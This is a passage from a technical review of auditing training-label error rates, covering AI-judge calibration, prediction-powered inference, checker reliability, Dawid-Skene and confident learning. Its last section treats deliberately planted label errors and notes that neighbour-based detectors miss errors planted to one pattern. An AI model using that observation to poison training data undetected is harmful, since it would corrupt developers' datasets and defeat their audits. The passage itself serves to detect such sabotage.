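Lee and colleagues also asked whether a fixed number of human checks is better spent on calibrating a judge or on estimating the rate directly. They assumed that the judge could read unlimited labels for free. If its sensitivity and specificity are both q, calibration is better only when the error rate is within

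1/2 ± √[1/2 − 1/(4(2q − 1)²)]

| Judge's sensitivity and specificity | Error rates at which calibrating the judge is better |
|---|---|
| 85% | None |
| 90% | 17% to 83% |
| 95% | 6% to 94% |
| 99% | 1.04% to 98.96% |

Even a judge that is right 99% of the time doesn't help when only 1% of the labels are wrong. In the example where 3% are wrong, the corrected estimate has 2.3 times the variance of the human-only one, so it would take about 2,300 human checks with the judge to match the precision of 1,000 without it. If the judge's sensitivity is 90%, it reduces the number of human checks needed only once its specificity reaches about 98%.

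Lee and colleagues placed seven judges on this scale. None met the condition on Chatbot Arena, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another set of human preferences, so the result depends on the task as well as the judge.

Choi and colleagues made a similar comparison on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with known answers. Eight models judged one another's answers, which gave 56 pairs and more than 413,000 verdicts. For only six pairs, calibrating the judge would have taken fewer human labels than checking the answers directly. The largest saving was 31%, with GPT-5.5 judging Llama-3.1-8B. On MMMU-Pro, a test that includes images, no pair saved any labels. These results are best cases because the calculation leaves out the effort of finding enough wrong answers for calibration.

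A judge can have high accuracy and still be poor. Claude Sonnet 5 was right about 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, but calibrating it would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. GPT-5.5 answered about 80% of the questions correctly, so a judge that accepted every answer would have scored almost as well. Similarly, if 3% of the labels in a set are wrong, a judge that passes every label is 97% accurate but finds none of the errors.

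### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a method that makes no assumptions about how the judge errs. It takes the judge's average over all the labels and subtracts the error in that average, which the auditor measures on a random human-checked sample:

p̂ = r_all − (r_sample − k/m)

Suppose an AI judge rejects 7.55% of all the labels. In a random sample of m = 1,000 labels, it rejects 85 (r_sample = 8.5%), while people checking the same labels find k = 33 wrong (3.3%). The judge has overcounted by 8.5 − 3.3 = 5.2 percentage points in the sample. Subtracting this from its overall rejection rate gives an estimated error rate of 7.55 − 5.2 = 2.35% for all the labels.

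The sample is random, so the estimate is correct on average no matter how bad the judge is. But in the example, its variance is 1.7 times that of an estimate from the human checks alone. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, the estimate always has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction if the calibration labels are a random subset and the judge is imperfect.

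*PPI++* (2023) adds a weight, λ, that limits the judge's influence:

p̂ = k/m + λ(r_all − r_sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives the original method. For a large set, the best weight is the error rate among labels the judge rejects minus the error rate among those it passes. In the example, this is 35.8% − 0.3%, or about 0.35. The share of rejected labels in the sample was 0.95 percentage points too high, so the estimate falls from 3.3% to 3.3 − 0.35 × 0.95, or about 3.0%. The variance is 70% of the human-only figure, so about 700 human checks with the judge give the same precision as 1,000 without it.

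*PPI++* states that its intervals "always improve" on those from human labels alone. *No Free Lunch* (Mani, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows that this isn't true of small samples, because the auditor has to estimate λ from the same scarce human labels. For normally distributed data, the method improves on human labels alone only if the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth is above 1/√(n − 2), or about 0.10 with 100 checks. The judge in the example has a correlation of 0.55, but 100 checks would find only about three wrong labels, which is very little evidence for choosing λ.

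Mani and colleagues also found that intervals tend to be too narrow when the same labels are used to set the weight and produce the estimate. Auditors can avoid this by splitting the sample in half and using each half to set the weight for the other. If human checkers find only two or three errors in total, the exact bound from the human checks alone is safer.

Chen and colleagues tried these methods on votes comparing Claude Opus 4 with each of three other models. Each pair had 414 to 494 votes, and a random tenth of them served as the human sample. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 points wide with the tuned method, 35 to 44 with the original and 76 to 96 with Rogan-Gladen. The ordinary formula would have given intervals of about 23 to 26 points from the 41 to 49 human votes alone, so using the judges did not reduce the number of human votes needed. The judges predicted the votes poorly,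 with Se + Sp − 1 between 0.14 and 0.46.

Better correction methods can't remove this limit. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) prove that if the judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, correcting its scores can't reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. They found even smaller savings in practice. For a label audit, the corresponding condition is that no more than half of the labels the judge rejects are wrong. The judge in the example meets this condition, since 36% of the labels it rejects are wrong.

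### Using the judge to choose what people check

The limit applies when people check a simple random sample. An auditor can save more by running the judge first and treating the labels it rejects and the labels it passes as two strata. Neyman's rule would then assign 408 of 1,000 checks to the 3,020 rejected labels and 592 to the 36,980 passed ones. The table shows how many human checks each method needs to match the precision of 1,000 random checks without a judge, at an error rate of 3%:

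| Sensitivity | Specificity | Rogan-Gladen | Original prediction-powered inference | Tuned version | Strata by verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 530 | 430 | 350 | 170 |
| 90% | 95% | 2,320 | 1,700 | 700 | 270 |
| 70% | 95% | 4,260 | 1,920 | 810 | 520 |
| 90% | 80% | 11,070 | 5,520 | 920 | 500 |

These figures come from the variance formulas for a very large set and assume that the auditor knows the best weight and the best split, so a real audit would save less. As with the earlier strata, the savings don't apply when the audit needs a strict upper bound on the error rate. With 592 checks on the passed labels, people would find about two errors, which gives an upper bound of about 1.1% for that stratum, more than three times its true rate.

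If an AI model wrote the labels, auditors can use its stated confidence to define the strata, without a separate judge. In the audits of GPT-5.5 described earlier, Choi and colleagues had the model rate its confidence in each answer from 1 to 100, then grouped the answers into bands of 20 points and merged the small bands. This saved about a fifth of the checks.

Stated confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, all eight models were overconfident, by 10 to 60 points on average. The audits of GPT-5.5 still gave nearly unbiased estimates, because they used confidence only to group items and estimated the error rates from random checks.

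### Reusing a calibration sample

A developer who receives a batch every week would like to calibrate the judge only once. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this because it allows the error rate to change between batches. Suppose the calibration batch had 10% errors and the new one has 3%. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay at 90% and 95%, Rogan-Gladen gives 3%. The original form of prediction-powered inference gives about 4%, and the tuned form about 6%, because both reuse figures that depend on the old error rate.

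*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) mainly examines whether a judge's sensitivity and specificity do stay the same. Fiedler compared two small models on MMLU-Pro's biology questions, where Gemma 3 12B's accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B's. Two AI judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler calibrated both judges only on Qwen's answers and applied the correction to both models.

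Gemma was actually ahead, but the corrected results put it behind by 33.0 points with one judge and 21.8 with the other, and both 95% intervals were entirely below zero. The raw scores were also wrong, but by less, putting Gemma 12.7 and 11.5 points behind. The main cause was that the judges accepted about 98% of Qwen's correct answers but only 75% of Gemma's. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate calibration for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but overstated its lead at about 14 points.

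The same thing could happen with two contractors. Suppose the judge has a specificity of 95% on the first contractor's labels and 93% on the second's, perhaps because the second handles more ambiguous topics. If both have a true error rate of 3%, a correction calibrated on the first would give an estimated error rate of 5.3% for the second.

Fiedler recommends measuring sensitivity + specificity − 1, known as Youden's J, separately for each group. At J = 0, the judge rejects the same share of wrong labels as of correct ones, so its verdicts carry no information and the Rogan-Gladen formula divides by zero. When J is near zero, small calibration errors produce large errors in the corrected estimate. The estimate's variance grows with 1/J², and any bias from a mismatched calibration grows with 1/J.

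Sharing a calibration between two models isn't necessarily safe, even if their values of J are similar. On the mathematics questions, the difference in J could have been due to chance, yet shared calibration still made Gemma appear 8.9 and 5.7 points worse than the other model when the two were practically equal.

A high J is also less reassuring when errors are rare. The judge in the 3% example has a J of 0.85, higher than any in Fiedler's experiments, but the Rogan-Gladen estimate based on it is still worse than an estimate from human checks alone. A judge with a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 99% has the same J but would cut the variance to 63% of the human-only figure. An audit report should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately.

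A judge's average error rate can also hide large differences within a batch. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 check short answers for specific claims. The model marked 10.4% of the missing claims as present and 0.1% of the present claims as missing. Five of the 130 checklist lines accounted for 25 of its 85 errors. For safety labels, the equivalent would be a judge that misreads one clause of the policy. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) allows for such differences with a version of its estimator that treats the judge's performance separately in different groups.

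### Judges that share the labels' biases

An AI judge is least likely to notice mistakes that it would have made. Suppose an AI model wrote the 40,000 labels, and the judge comes from the same family. 3% of the labels are wrong. Two-thirds of these errors come from a misunderstanding that both models share, and the judge misses them all. It catches 90% of the rest, so its sensitivity on these labels is 30%. If the auditor instead uses a sensitivity of 90%, measured on labels written by people, the Rogan-Gladen correction gives an error rate of 0.9% rather than 3%.

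A random human sample guards against this because it includes labels that the judge passed. If people checked only the labels the judge rejected, they would never find the shared errors. Among 1,000 random labels, people would find about 30 errors, including about 21 that the judge had passed. Tuned prediction-powered inference would lower the judge's weight to about 0.13 and still estimate the error rate at 3% on average. Using the judge would save only about 3% of the human checks, but it wouldn't bias the estimate.

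Nectar, a public dataset in which GPT-4 ranked seven answers to each prompt, shows how a judge's bias toward long answers can go unnoticed. According to *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026), GPT-4 rewarded detail, and its rankings had a correlation of 0.53 with length. When the researchers removed another judge's preference for length, the share of GPT-4's top two answers that it found fell from 58% to 52%. A judge that shares GPT-4's preference for long answers therefore looks better when measured against GPT-4's rankings than one that doesn't. Testing whether that preference is a fault requires reference labels from a different source.

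Hiding which model produced a text helps only partly, because traces of the model's style may remain (*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, 2026). Using better models as judges reduces bias but doesn't eliminate it. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured how susceptible judges were to 12 biases, such as a preference for longer or more assertive answers. The overall susceptibility rate was 35% for GPT-3.5-Turbo and 10% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the least biased judge in the comparison.

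Using several judges also gives less protection than it seems to, because judges can share mistakes even if they often disagree, as the three that examined HH did. When judges share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than the number of judges suggests, according to *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026). The paper's adjustment for shared errors requires about 100 trusted labels, so it doesn't remove the need for human checks. Its experiments mainly used small models, and the size of the effect may differ for stronger ones.

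The prompt can introduce bias too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) kept the answers fixed and changed only the mix of "yes" and "no" verdicts among the examples in the judge's instructions. With mostly "yes" examples, the judge accepted more answers than people did, by 29.5 points on one test of questions about videos and 19.5 on another. Mostly "no" examples had no comparable effect. In a label audit, a typical set of examples would contain mostly correct labels, which could make the judge pass too many errors. The auditor should balance the examples and calibrate the judge with the exact prompt used in the audit.

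Showing the judge the submitted label may also influence its verdict. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) tested judges on whether two database entries described the same thing. Changing the displayed decision moved their scores by more than 2 points in 53% to 99% of the pairs. The researchers note that a good judge should also react to a wrong decision, so the shift alone doesn't prove bias. Having the judge label each item before seeing the submitted label, as suggested earlier for all checkers, keeps that label from influencing its initial verdict.

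### What changes when the object is a training label

Lee and colleagues and Fiedler studied how well an AI model performs, and most of their tests gave scores between 20% and 85%. The same formulas work for labels if "wrong label" replaces "wrong answer", but at error rates of a few percent the judge's false alarms matter far more. A label audit also covers a fixed set of labels. The judge can read all of them, so the term r(1 − r)/n disappears and nearly all the uncertainty comes from the sample that humans check.

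For preference labels, the judge's preferences may differ from the annotators'. Suppose 10% of the preference labels are wrong under the written rule, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 70%. It would reject 34% of the labels, and tuned prediction-powered inference would save only about 6% of the human checks. The judge is more likely to be useful for safety labels under a detailed policy, which gives it a clearer standard. All these calculations also assume that the human verdicts are correct, an assumption questioned in the next section.

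The biggest difference is that a developer auditing training labels can act on individual verdicts by correcting or removing wrong labels. In an evaluation, only the model's overall score matters. If the developer in the 3% example deletes all 3,020 rejected labels, the error rate among the rest falls to about 0.3%. But 1,940 of the deleted labels were correct, and removing them shifts the dataset towards the judge's verdicts on difficult cases. Having experts check the rejected labels avoids this loss but requires 3,020 human checks. Either way, about 120 wrong labels remain among those the judge passed, and there could be many more if the judge shares the labels' biases. The developer can find out only by having people check a random sample of the passed labels.

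## What if the checkers are wrong too?

When checkers reject some good labels, they raise the minimum error rate that an audit can report. Suppose 200 of 10,000 labels (2%) are wrong, and the checkers catch all of them but also reject 3% of the 9,800 good ones. They report 200 + 294 = 494 errors, a rate of 4.9%, and about 60% of the labels they reject are good. If every label were correct, they would still report a 3% error rate.

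Checking more labels narrows the confidence interval, but the interval stays centered on the wrong error rate. With these checkers, the plan that allows seven errors in 390 checks would accept a batch only 10% of the time even if every label were correct. For the same batch, 299 checks with no reported errors, the minimum for a 1% bound, would occur in about one audit in 9,000.

Missed errors make the reported error rate too low. If checkers never reject a good label but miss a fifth of the wrong ones, 299 checks that find no errors put an upper bound of 1% on the errors checkers would catch, but 1.25% on all errors. When errors are rare, false rejections usually outnumber missed errors, as they do for AI judges, so the reported rate is usually too high.

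Choi and colleagues show that the previous section's correction for AI judges also works for human checkers, but an expert must first decide the right answers for a set of labels so that the checkers' accuracy can be measured. Suppose the checkers have a specificity of 97%, measured on 500 good labels, and a sensitivity of 90%. The corrected error rate then has a margin of error of at least 1.7 percentage points, however many labels they later check.

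### Why agreement is not accuracy

Two checkers who each err on 10% of yes-or-no verdicts, independently of each other, agree 82% of the time, because both are right on 81% of the labels (0.9 × 0.9) and both are wrong on 1%. If their mistakes have a correlation of 0.5, they agree 91% of the time, and if they make exactly the same mistakes, they always agree, even though each checker's error rate is still 10%.

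Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for the agreement expected by chance, doesn't measure accuracy either. For the independent checkers, kappa is 0.64 if half the labels are wrong but 0.12 if 2% are wrong, even though their accuracy is the same in both cases. Kappa is lower when nearly all labels are good because two people who pass most of them will often agree by chance.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* measured how often AI judges share mistakes on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with trusted preference labels. Five small open models, each with two prompts, made up a panel of ten judges. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.21, so by the design-effect formula they provided as much information as 10/(1 + 9 × 0.21) = 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were far more accurate, at 91% to 93%. But their mistakes had a correlation of 0.56, so the three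 provided as much information as 1.4 independent judges.

Wrong reference labels could explain part of the higher correlation, because accurate judges all appear to fail on a pair whose reference label is wrong. If 4.5% of the reference labels were wrong, judges with independent mistakes and 92% measured accuracy would show a correlation of about 0.5. The researchers found that randomly flipping up to 10% of the reference labels hardly changed the correlation, but they reported this test for the ten weaker judges, whose own mistakes far outnumber any errors in the reference labels.

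### Second checks and expert rulings

Suppose now that the checkers catch 90% of the 200 wrong labels and still reject 3% of the good ones. The table compares four audits of the 10,000 labels, assuming that the expert is always right:

| Procedure | Expert rulings | Reported errors | False | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check per label | 0 | 474 | 294 | 20 |
| A second checker re-examines the rejected labels, and both must reject | 0 | 171 | 9 | 38 |
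| Two checks per label, and an expert settles disagreements | 606 | 207 | 9 | 2 |
| The same, but the checkers share some false rejections (correlation 0.3) | 435 | 292 | 94 | 2 |

Re-examining only the rejected labels removes most false errors but increases missed errors, because the second checker passes some wrong labels that the first had caught. Having an expert settle disagreements (adjudication) brings the reported error rate to 2.1%, close to the true 2%. But if both checkers wrongly reject some of the same labels, the reported rate rises to 2.9%. The checkers also disagree less often, so the audit looks more reliable even though its estimate is less accurate.

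### Which verdicts should go to an expert?

An auditor can detect mistakes that both checkers make only by sending the expert some of the labels they agree on, as well as those they dispute. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (Chew and Williams, 2026) describes how to do this without biasing the estimate. Two people check a random sample, and an expert rules on a random part of it. The probability ρ that a label goes to the expert can be higher when the checkers disagree, but the auditor must know it and keep it above zero for every label.

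A model then predicts m, the chance that the expert would call the label wrong, from the two verdicts and other data such as an AI judge's score. Each checked label contributes

m + (V/ρ) × (A − m)

to the estimate. V is 1 if the expert ruled on the label and 0 if not, and A is 1 if the expert found it wrong and 0 if correct. Suppose both checkers passed a label, m is 1% and ρ is 5%. The label contributes 0.01 if the expert doesn't see it, −0.19 if the expert finds it correct and 19.81 if the expert finds it wrong. These contributions average out to the true rate even if m is badly off or the checkers share mistakes. A second correction of the same form extends the result from the checked sample to the whole dataset.

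Chew and Williams suggest that people check 10% to 20% of the items and that an expert rule on 10% to 25% of those, mostly disagreements. In their simulations with this kind of selection, a disagreement was 11 times as likely to go to the expert as an agreed verdict. An auditor with 40,000 labels might have 4,000 checked twice and send 400 of those to an expert. If the checkers disagreed on 6%, as in the third row of the table, the expert would see about 166 of the disagreements (69%) and 234 of the agreed verdicts (6%).

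The simulations compared this method with one that ignores every human verdict except the expert's. In estimating the share of items with a given property (about 43%), the new method reduced the typical error by 19% with accurate checkers and 12% with moderately accurate ones. With poor checkers and expert rulings on only a tenth of the sample, the reduction was about 1%. The method was also tested on 116,000 Wikipedia comments that crowdworkers had rated for personal attacks, with a separate panel of crowdworkers as the reference. There it reduced the error by 15% in estimating how attacks were related to whether the writer was logged in.

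When the checkers' majority verdict was treated as correct, nominal 95% intervals for the 43% share contained the true value only 82%, 57% and 43% of the time in the three simulations. The new method's intervals contained it 94% to 95% of the time. Estimates based on the majority verdicts were off by less than one percentage point on average, because mistakes in the two directions largely cancelled out. They wouldn't cancel in an audit where 2% of labels are wrong, because checkers would have far more good labels to reject by mistake than bad labels to miss.

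The evidence for concentrating on disagreements is weaker than the recommendation suggests. With the same number of rulings, the new method's advantage over the expert-only method was 5 to 10 points larger when disagreements had priority than when the expert's cases were chosen evenly, though the intervals overlapped. But each comparison used the same selection rule for both methods, so the advantage could be larger partly because the expert-only method did worse.

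Trusting the model's predictions of the expert's rulings without the correction is risky. In the simulations, nominal 95% intervals for a regression coefficient contained the true value only 26% of the time with moderate checkers and 7% with poor ones. The full method also depends on the expert being accurate. When the simulated expert was wrong in 5% of cases, more often for some kinds of item than others, the full method's intervals contained the true value 78% of the time instead of 94%.

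### Estimating accuracy without reference labels

If at least three people check the same labels, a statistical model can estimate both the checkers' accuracy and the labels' error rate without an expert. In 1979, Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the standard method, which they used to work out patients' true responses from conflicting records. It assumes that each label is either correct or wrong, that each checker has a fixed sensitivity and specificity, and that the checkers' mistakes are independent of one another given whether the label is correct. *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences* (2019) calls this a simplification of reality that has still proved very useful.

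The usual procedure is:

1. Start from the majority verdict on each label.
2. Treating those verdicts as the truth, calculate the error rate and each checker's sensitivity and specificity.
3. Use these figures to calculate the probability that each label is wrong.
4. Repeat step 2 with the probabilities as fractional counts, then step 3, until the figures stop changing.

In step 3, the probability that a label is wrong is proportional to the error rate p multiplied by Se for each checker that rejected the label and by 1 − Se for each that passed it, where Se is that checker's sensitivity. The probability that the label is correct is proportional to 1 − p multiplied by 1 − Sp for each rejection and by Sp for each pass, where Sp is the checker's specificity.

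In an invented set of 10,000 labels, 10% are wrong. Checkers A, B and C have sensitivities of 90%, 80% and 60% and specificities of 95%, 90% and 80%. The verdicts below are what the model would produce on average:

| A | B | C | Labels | Wrong by majority | Chance of being wrong after one round | Final chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reject | Reject | Reject | 441 | Yes | 99% | 98% |
| Reject | Reject | Pass | 324 | Yes | 89% | 89% |
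| Reject | Pass | Reject | 189 | Yes | 64% | 57% |
| Pass | Reject | Reject | 219 | Yes | 53% | 22% |
| Reject | Pass | Pass | 396 | No | 12% | 18% |
| Pass | Reject | Pass | 716 | No | 8% | 4% |
| Pass | Pass | Reject | 1,551 | No | 2% | 1% |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 6,164 | No | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Estimated error rate | | | | 11.7% | 11.1% | 10.0% |

The fourth row changes most. Two of the three checkers reject these labels, but the method gradually gives more weight to A, who passes them. The final figures for this row give 0.10 × 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.0048 for "wrong" and 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0171 for "correct", so the chance that one of these labels is wrong is 0.0048/0.0219, or 22%. The method exactly recovers the true error rate because the example follows the method's assumptions.

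### Two truths behind the same verdicts

With only two checkers, the verdicts may fit several error rates equally well, a problem that statisticians call non-identifiability. In this example, the checkers agree 82% of the time:

| | First truth | Second truth |
|---|---|---|
| Labels that are wrong | 10% | 20% |
| Wrong labels that each checker catches | 90% | 66% |
| Good labels that each checker rejects | 10% | 6% |
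| *Resulting verdicts* | | |
| Both reject | 9% | 9% |
| Only one rejects | 18% | 18% |
| Both pass | 73% | 73% |

The auditor can't tell which truth is right by collecting more verdicts from the same two checkers. Two checkers produce four combinations of verdicts, whose shares must add up to 100%, so the auditor has three independent numbers to work out five unknowns: the error rate and two accuracy figures per checker. A third checker with the same accuracy would let the auditor tell the two truths apart, because the three would unanimously reject 7.4% of the labels under the first truth and 5.8% under the second.

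*Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) shows that three checkers' verdicts cannot distinguish the labels' error rate from its complement. The eight counts in the earlier table would fit equally well if 90% of the labels were wrong and the checkers mostly rejected the correct ones. The auditor has to rule this out by assuming that checkers reject wrong labels more often than correct ones. According to *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024), the method also needs many items labelled by the same three people, and each person's answers must carry some information about the truth. Comparing annotators two at a time can be enough if, for every class, at least one of them is an expert at recognising it.

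Independence is the hardest condition to meet in a label audit. Suppose three checkers all reject the same 300 of 10,000 labels. All 300 may be wrong, or only 100 may be wrong and the checkers may have rejected the other 200 because they all misread the same sentence in the policy. The verdicts are identical in both cases, so the method estimates an error rate of 3% either way. The model also has no term for item difficulty, as *Inferring ground truth from multi-annotator ordinal data* (2013) notes, although difficult items tend to cause several people to make mistakes at once.

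### Noise transition matrices

A noise transition matrix describes mistakes in the submitted labels themselves. It gives the chance that each true label is recorded as each other label:

| True label | Recorded as "safe" | Recorded as "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 97% | 3% |
| Unsafe | 20% | 80% |

If 10% of the texts are truly unsafe, the error rate is 0.9 × 3% + 0.1 × 20% = 4.7%.

The simplest way to estimate the matrix is to have experts label a sample and count how the submitted labels differ from theirs. *Analysing the Noise Model Error for Realistic Noisy Label Data* (Hedderich, Zhu and Klakow, 2021) shows that the estimate of each entry T has variance T(1 − T)/n, where n is the number of sampled items with that true label. Estimating the 20% above to within 8 points takes about 100 truly unsafe texts, or about 1,000 random checks. The formula was accurate on two datasets with real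 labeling mistakes, except for the smallest samples. In one of these datasets, most words belonged to a single class, and random sampling gave about three times the squared error of sampling equally from each true class.

Confident learning estimates the matrix without experts. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, set out these steps:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it predict the labels of the rest, rotating the parts until every item has a prediction from a model that didn't train on it.
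2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the items labelled with it. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Count an item as truly belonging to a class if its predicted probability for that class reaches the threshold. If it reaches several thresholds, choose the class with the highest probability.
4. Scale up the counts to match the number of items with each submitted label.

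Suppose annotators marked 9,000 texts "safe" and 1,000 "unsafe", and the thresholds are 92% for "safe" and 70% for "unsafe". A text marked "safe" with a 75% predicted chance of being unsafe counts as an error, while one with a 60% chance reaches neither threshold and isn't counted. If 7,600 of the texts marked "safe" count as safe and 400 as unsafe, scaling those counts up to all 9,000 gives 8,550 and 450. If 720 of the texts marked "unsafe" count as unsafe and 80 as safe, scaling up to all 1,000 gives 900 and 100. The estimated error rate is (450 + 100)/10,000, or 5.5%.

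Another method, like the algorithm that gave the 15% figure for the harmless part of HH, uses similar examples. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, treat the recorded labels of an item and its two nearest neighbours as three annotators' verdicts on one item. The method calculates the matrix from how often these labels match. *Beyond Images* (2022) cautions that neighbours are less reliable when the numerical features used to find them are poor.

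Both methods assume that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true label. Safety labels violate this assumption because annotators mislabel borderline texts more often than obvious ones. The methods fit preference labels even less well. Two similar prompts may come with quite different pairs of answers, so if the first answer is better for one prompt, there is no reason to expect the same for the other.

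### Tests on real mistakes

Estimation without reference labels has had mixed results on real verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) applied the Dawid-Skene method to nine AI judges' verdicts on four datasets. On MNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the method got 70.7% of the answers right, compared with 72.0% for a majority vote. On the other three datasets, it ranged from 0.1 points worse than the majority vote to 0.8 points better. The paper attributes the poor MNLI result to strong correlation between the judges' mistakes. Judges who make the same mistakes agree with one another, so the method can wrongly rate them as accurate.

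*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) tests confident learning on the 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set. The method flagged 5,440 of them (10.9%) as likely mislabeled, and crowdworkers confirmed 2,916 of those. Experts then reviewed randomly chosen flagged and unflagged images from each of the 1,000 classes and found that 41% of the flagged images and 16% of the unflagged ones were mislabeled. Because 89% of all the images were unflagged, these figures imply an overall error rate of about 19%.

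However, for more than half of the errors among the unflagged images, the submitted label and another label both fitted. If these cases count as correct, the overall error rate falls to about 9%. The original estimate of 10.9% is close to that rate, but not much more than half the rate when these cases count as errors. Even without them, about two-thirds of the errors were outside the flagged list.

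*AQuA* (Goswami, Sanil and colleagues, 2023) points out that many tests look only at flagged items, so they can't measure how many errors a method misses. The paper added artificial mistakes to 16 datasets and found that a method based on neighbours detected them best and confident learning worst. Artificial mistakes may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so that ranking may not hold in an actual audit.

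### Blind review and planted test items

Showing checkers the submitted label can change both how many wrong labels they miss and how many good ones they reject. Suppose that blind checkers catch 90% of wrong labels and reject 3% of good ones, and that seeing the submitted label lowers these figures to 45% and 1%. If 2% of the labels are wrong, checkers would reject 4.7% of all labels in a blind audit and 1.9% in an open one. The open audit's figure is closer to the true error rate, but its checkers miss 55% of the wrong labels, and 52% of the labels they reject are good. An auditor can measure the effect by randomly assigning labels to blind or open review and having an expert judge a random sample from each group.

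Northcutt and colleagues used an intermediate design, in which crowdworkers saw the submitted label and the classifier's suggestion as two options and could also choose "both" or "neither". The crowdworkers judged 42% of the labels wrong, and experts who reviewed the same flagged images judged 41% wrong. But the crowdworkers favoured the classifier's suggestion in 25% of cases and chose "neither" in 6%, compared with 18% and 11% for the experts. Seeing the suggestion may have influenced the crowdworkers, but the experts had a similar display and spent 13 times as long on each image, so time and knowledge could also explain the difference.

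An auditor can measure checkers' accuracy directly by planting test items whose right answers the auditor already knows. The auditor mixes these items into the normal work without marking them and leaves them out of the error count. If a checker catches 90 of 100 planted errors, the 95% interval for sensitivity is 82% to 95%. If the checker rejects 9 of 300 planted correct labels, the 95% interval for the false rejection rate is 1.4% to 5.6%. Planting errors saves a great deal of work because, at a 2% error rate, an expert would have to review about 5,000 random labels to find 100 natural errors.

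Planted errors are useful only if they are as hard to spot as real ones. Suppose checkers catch 90% of the planted errors but only 60% of the real ones, and reject 3% of good labels. If 2% of labels are actually wrong, the checkers would reject 4.1%, and correcting that figure using the planted items would give an estimate of 1.3%, which is too low. Swapping the labels on randomly chosen preference pairs creates this problem, because many swaps will be obvious. Errors that experts confirmed in earlier audits are better test items, though they leave out any kind of error earlier checkers never noticed. A high share of planted errors may also lead checkers to expect more mistakes and reject more good labels, so the auditor should spread the test items thinly over a long period.

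## How can rare or deliberately planted errors be found and bounded?

When only a few hundred labels in a million are wrong, a random sample of ordinary size may contain none of them. An auditor is more likely to find them by first using a flagging method to pick out the labels most likely to be wrong and having people review those. Checking a random sample of the remaining labels then gives an upper bound on the number of errors the method missed. The bound covers planted errors as well as honest mistakes, but only if checkers would recognise a planted error when they saw one.

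### The chance of drawing a rare error

Suppose 250 of 1,000,000 labels are wrong and a checker examines 3,000 at random. Each wrong label has a 0.3% chance of entering the sample. With N labels, K of them wrong, and n checks, the chance that the sample contains at least one wrong label is approximately

1 − (1 − n/N)^K = 1 − 0.997^250 = 53%

To raise this to 95%, the checker must examine

n = N × (1 − 0.05^(1/K)) ≈ 11,900

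labels, or roughly 3N/K. The size of the dataset hardly matters when the auditor wants to bound an error rate, but it matters a great deal when the target is a fixed number of errors:

| Labels in the set | Share that 250 errors represent | Chance that 3,000 checks include one | Checks for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.25% | over 99.9% | 1,190 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 53% | 11,900 |
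| 10,000,000 | 0.0025% | 7% | 119,100 |

An audit can draw a planted label and still accept the batch. One error in 3,000 checks gives an upper bound of 0.16%, which would satisfy most limits, and the 390-check plan described earlier would accept this batch almost every time. An auditor worried about sabotage therefore needs a separate rule for following up individual errors, for example by pulling other labels from the same annotator or with the same odd wording, which can lead to the rest of the planted labels. These extra labels aren't a random sample, so the auditor must exclude them from the error rate.

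Sampling each annotator separately still requires many checks. Suppose 1,000 annotators supplied 1,000 labels each, and one of them planted all 250 errors. Checking eleven randomly chosen labels from that person would find an error 96% of the time. But the auditor doesn't know whom to suspect, so they would have to check eleven labels from every annotator, or 11,000 in total.

### How flagging methods rank labels

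The simplest flagging method trains a model on part of the labels and ranks the rest by loss, which is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the label. The ranked labels must be kept out of training because a model can memorise wrong labels. For preference labels, the reward model's own loss is enough. If the reward model scores the chosen answer 2 points above the rejected one, the loss is 0.13, and if it scores the rejected answer 2 points higher, the loss is 2.13. The pairs with the highest loss are those where the reward model scores the answer the annotator rejected furthest above the one they chose.

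Other methods compare each label with the labels of similar items, as Zhu and colleagues and Song and colleagues did in their audits of HH. These methods are weak at detecting consistent errors. This would help an attacker, because 250 records planted to one pattern would be one another's nearest neighbours.

Influence functions estimate how a model would change if one training label counted slightly more. The influence of label i on a small set of trusted labels is

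influence = −g_trustedᵀ H⁻¹ g_i

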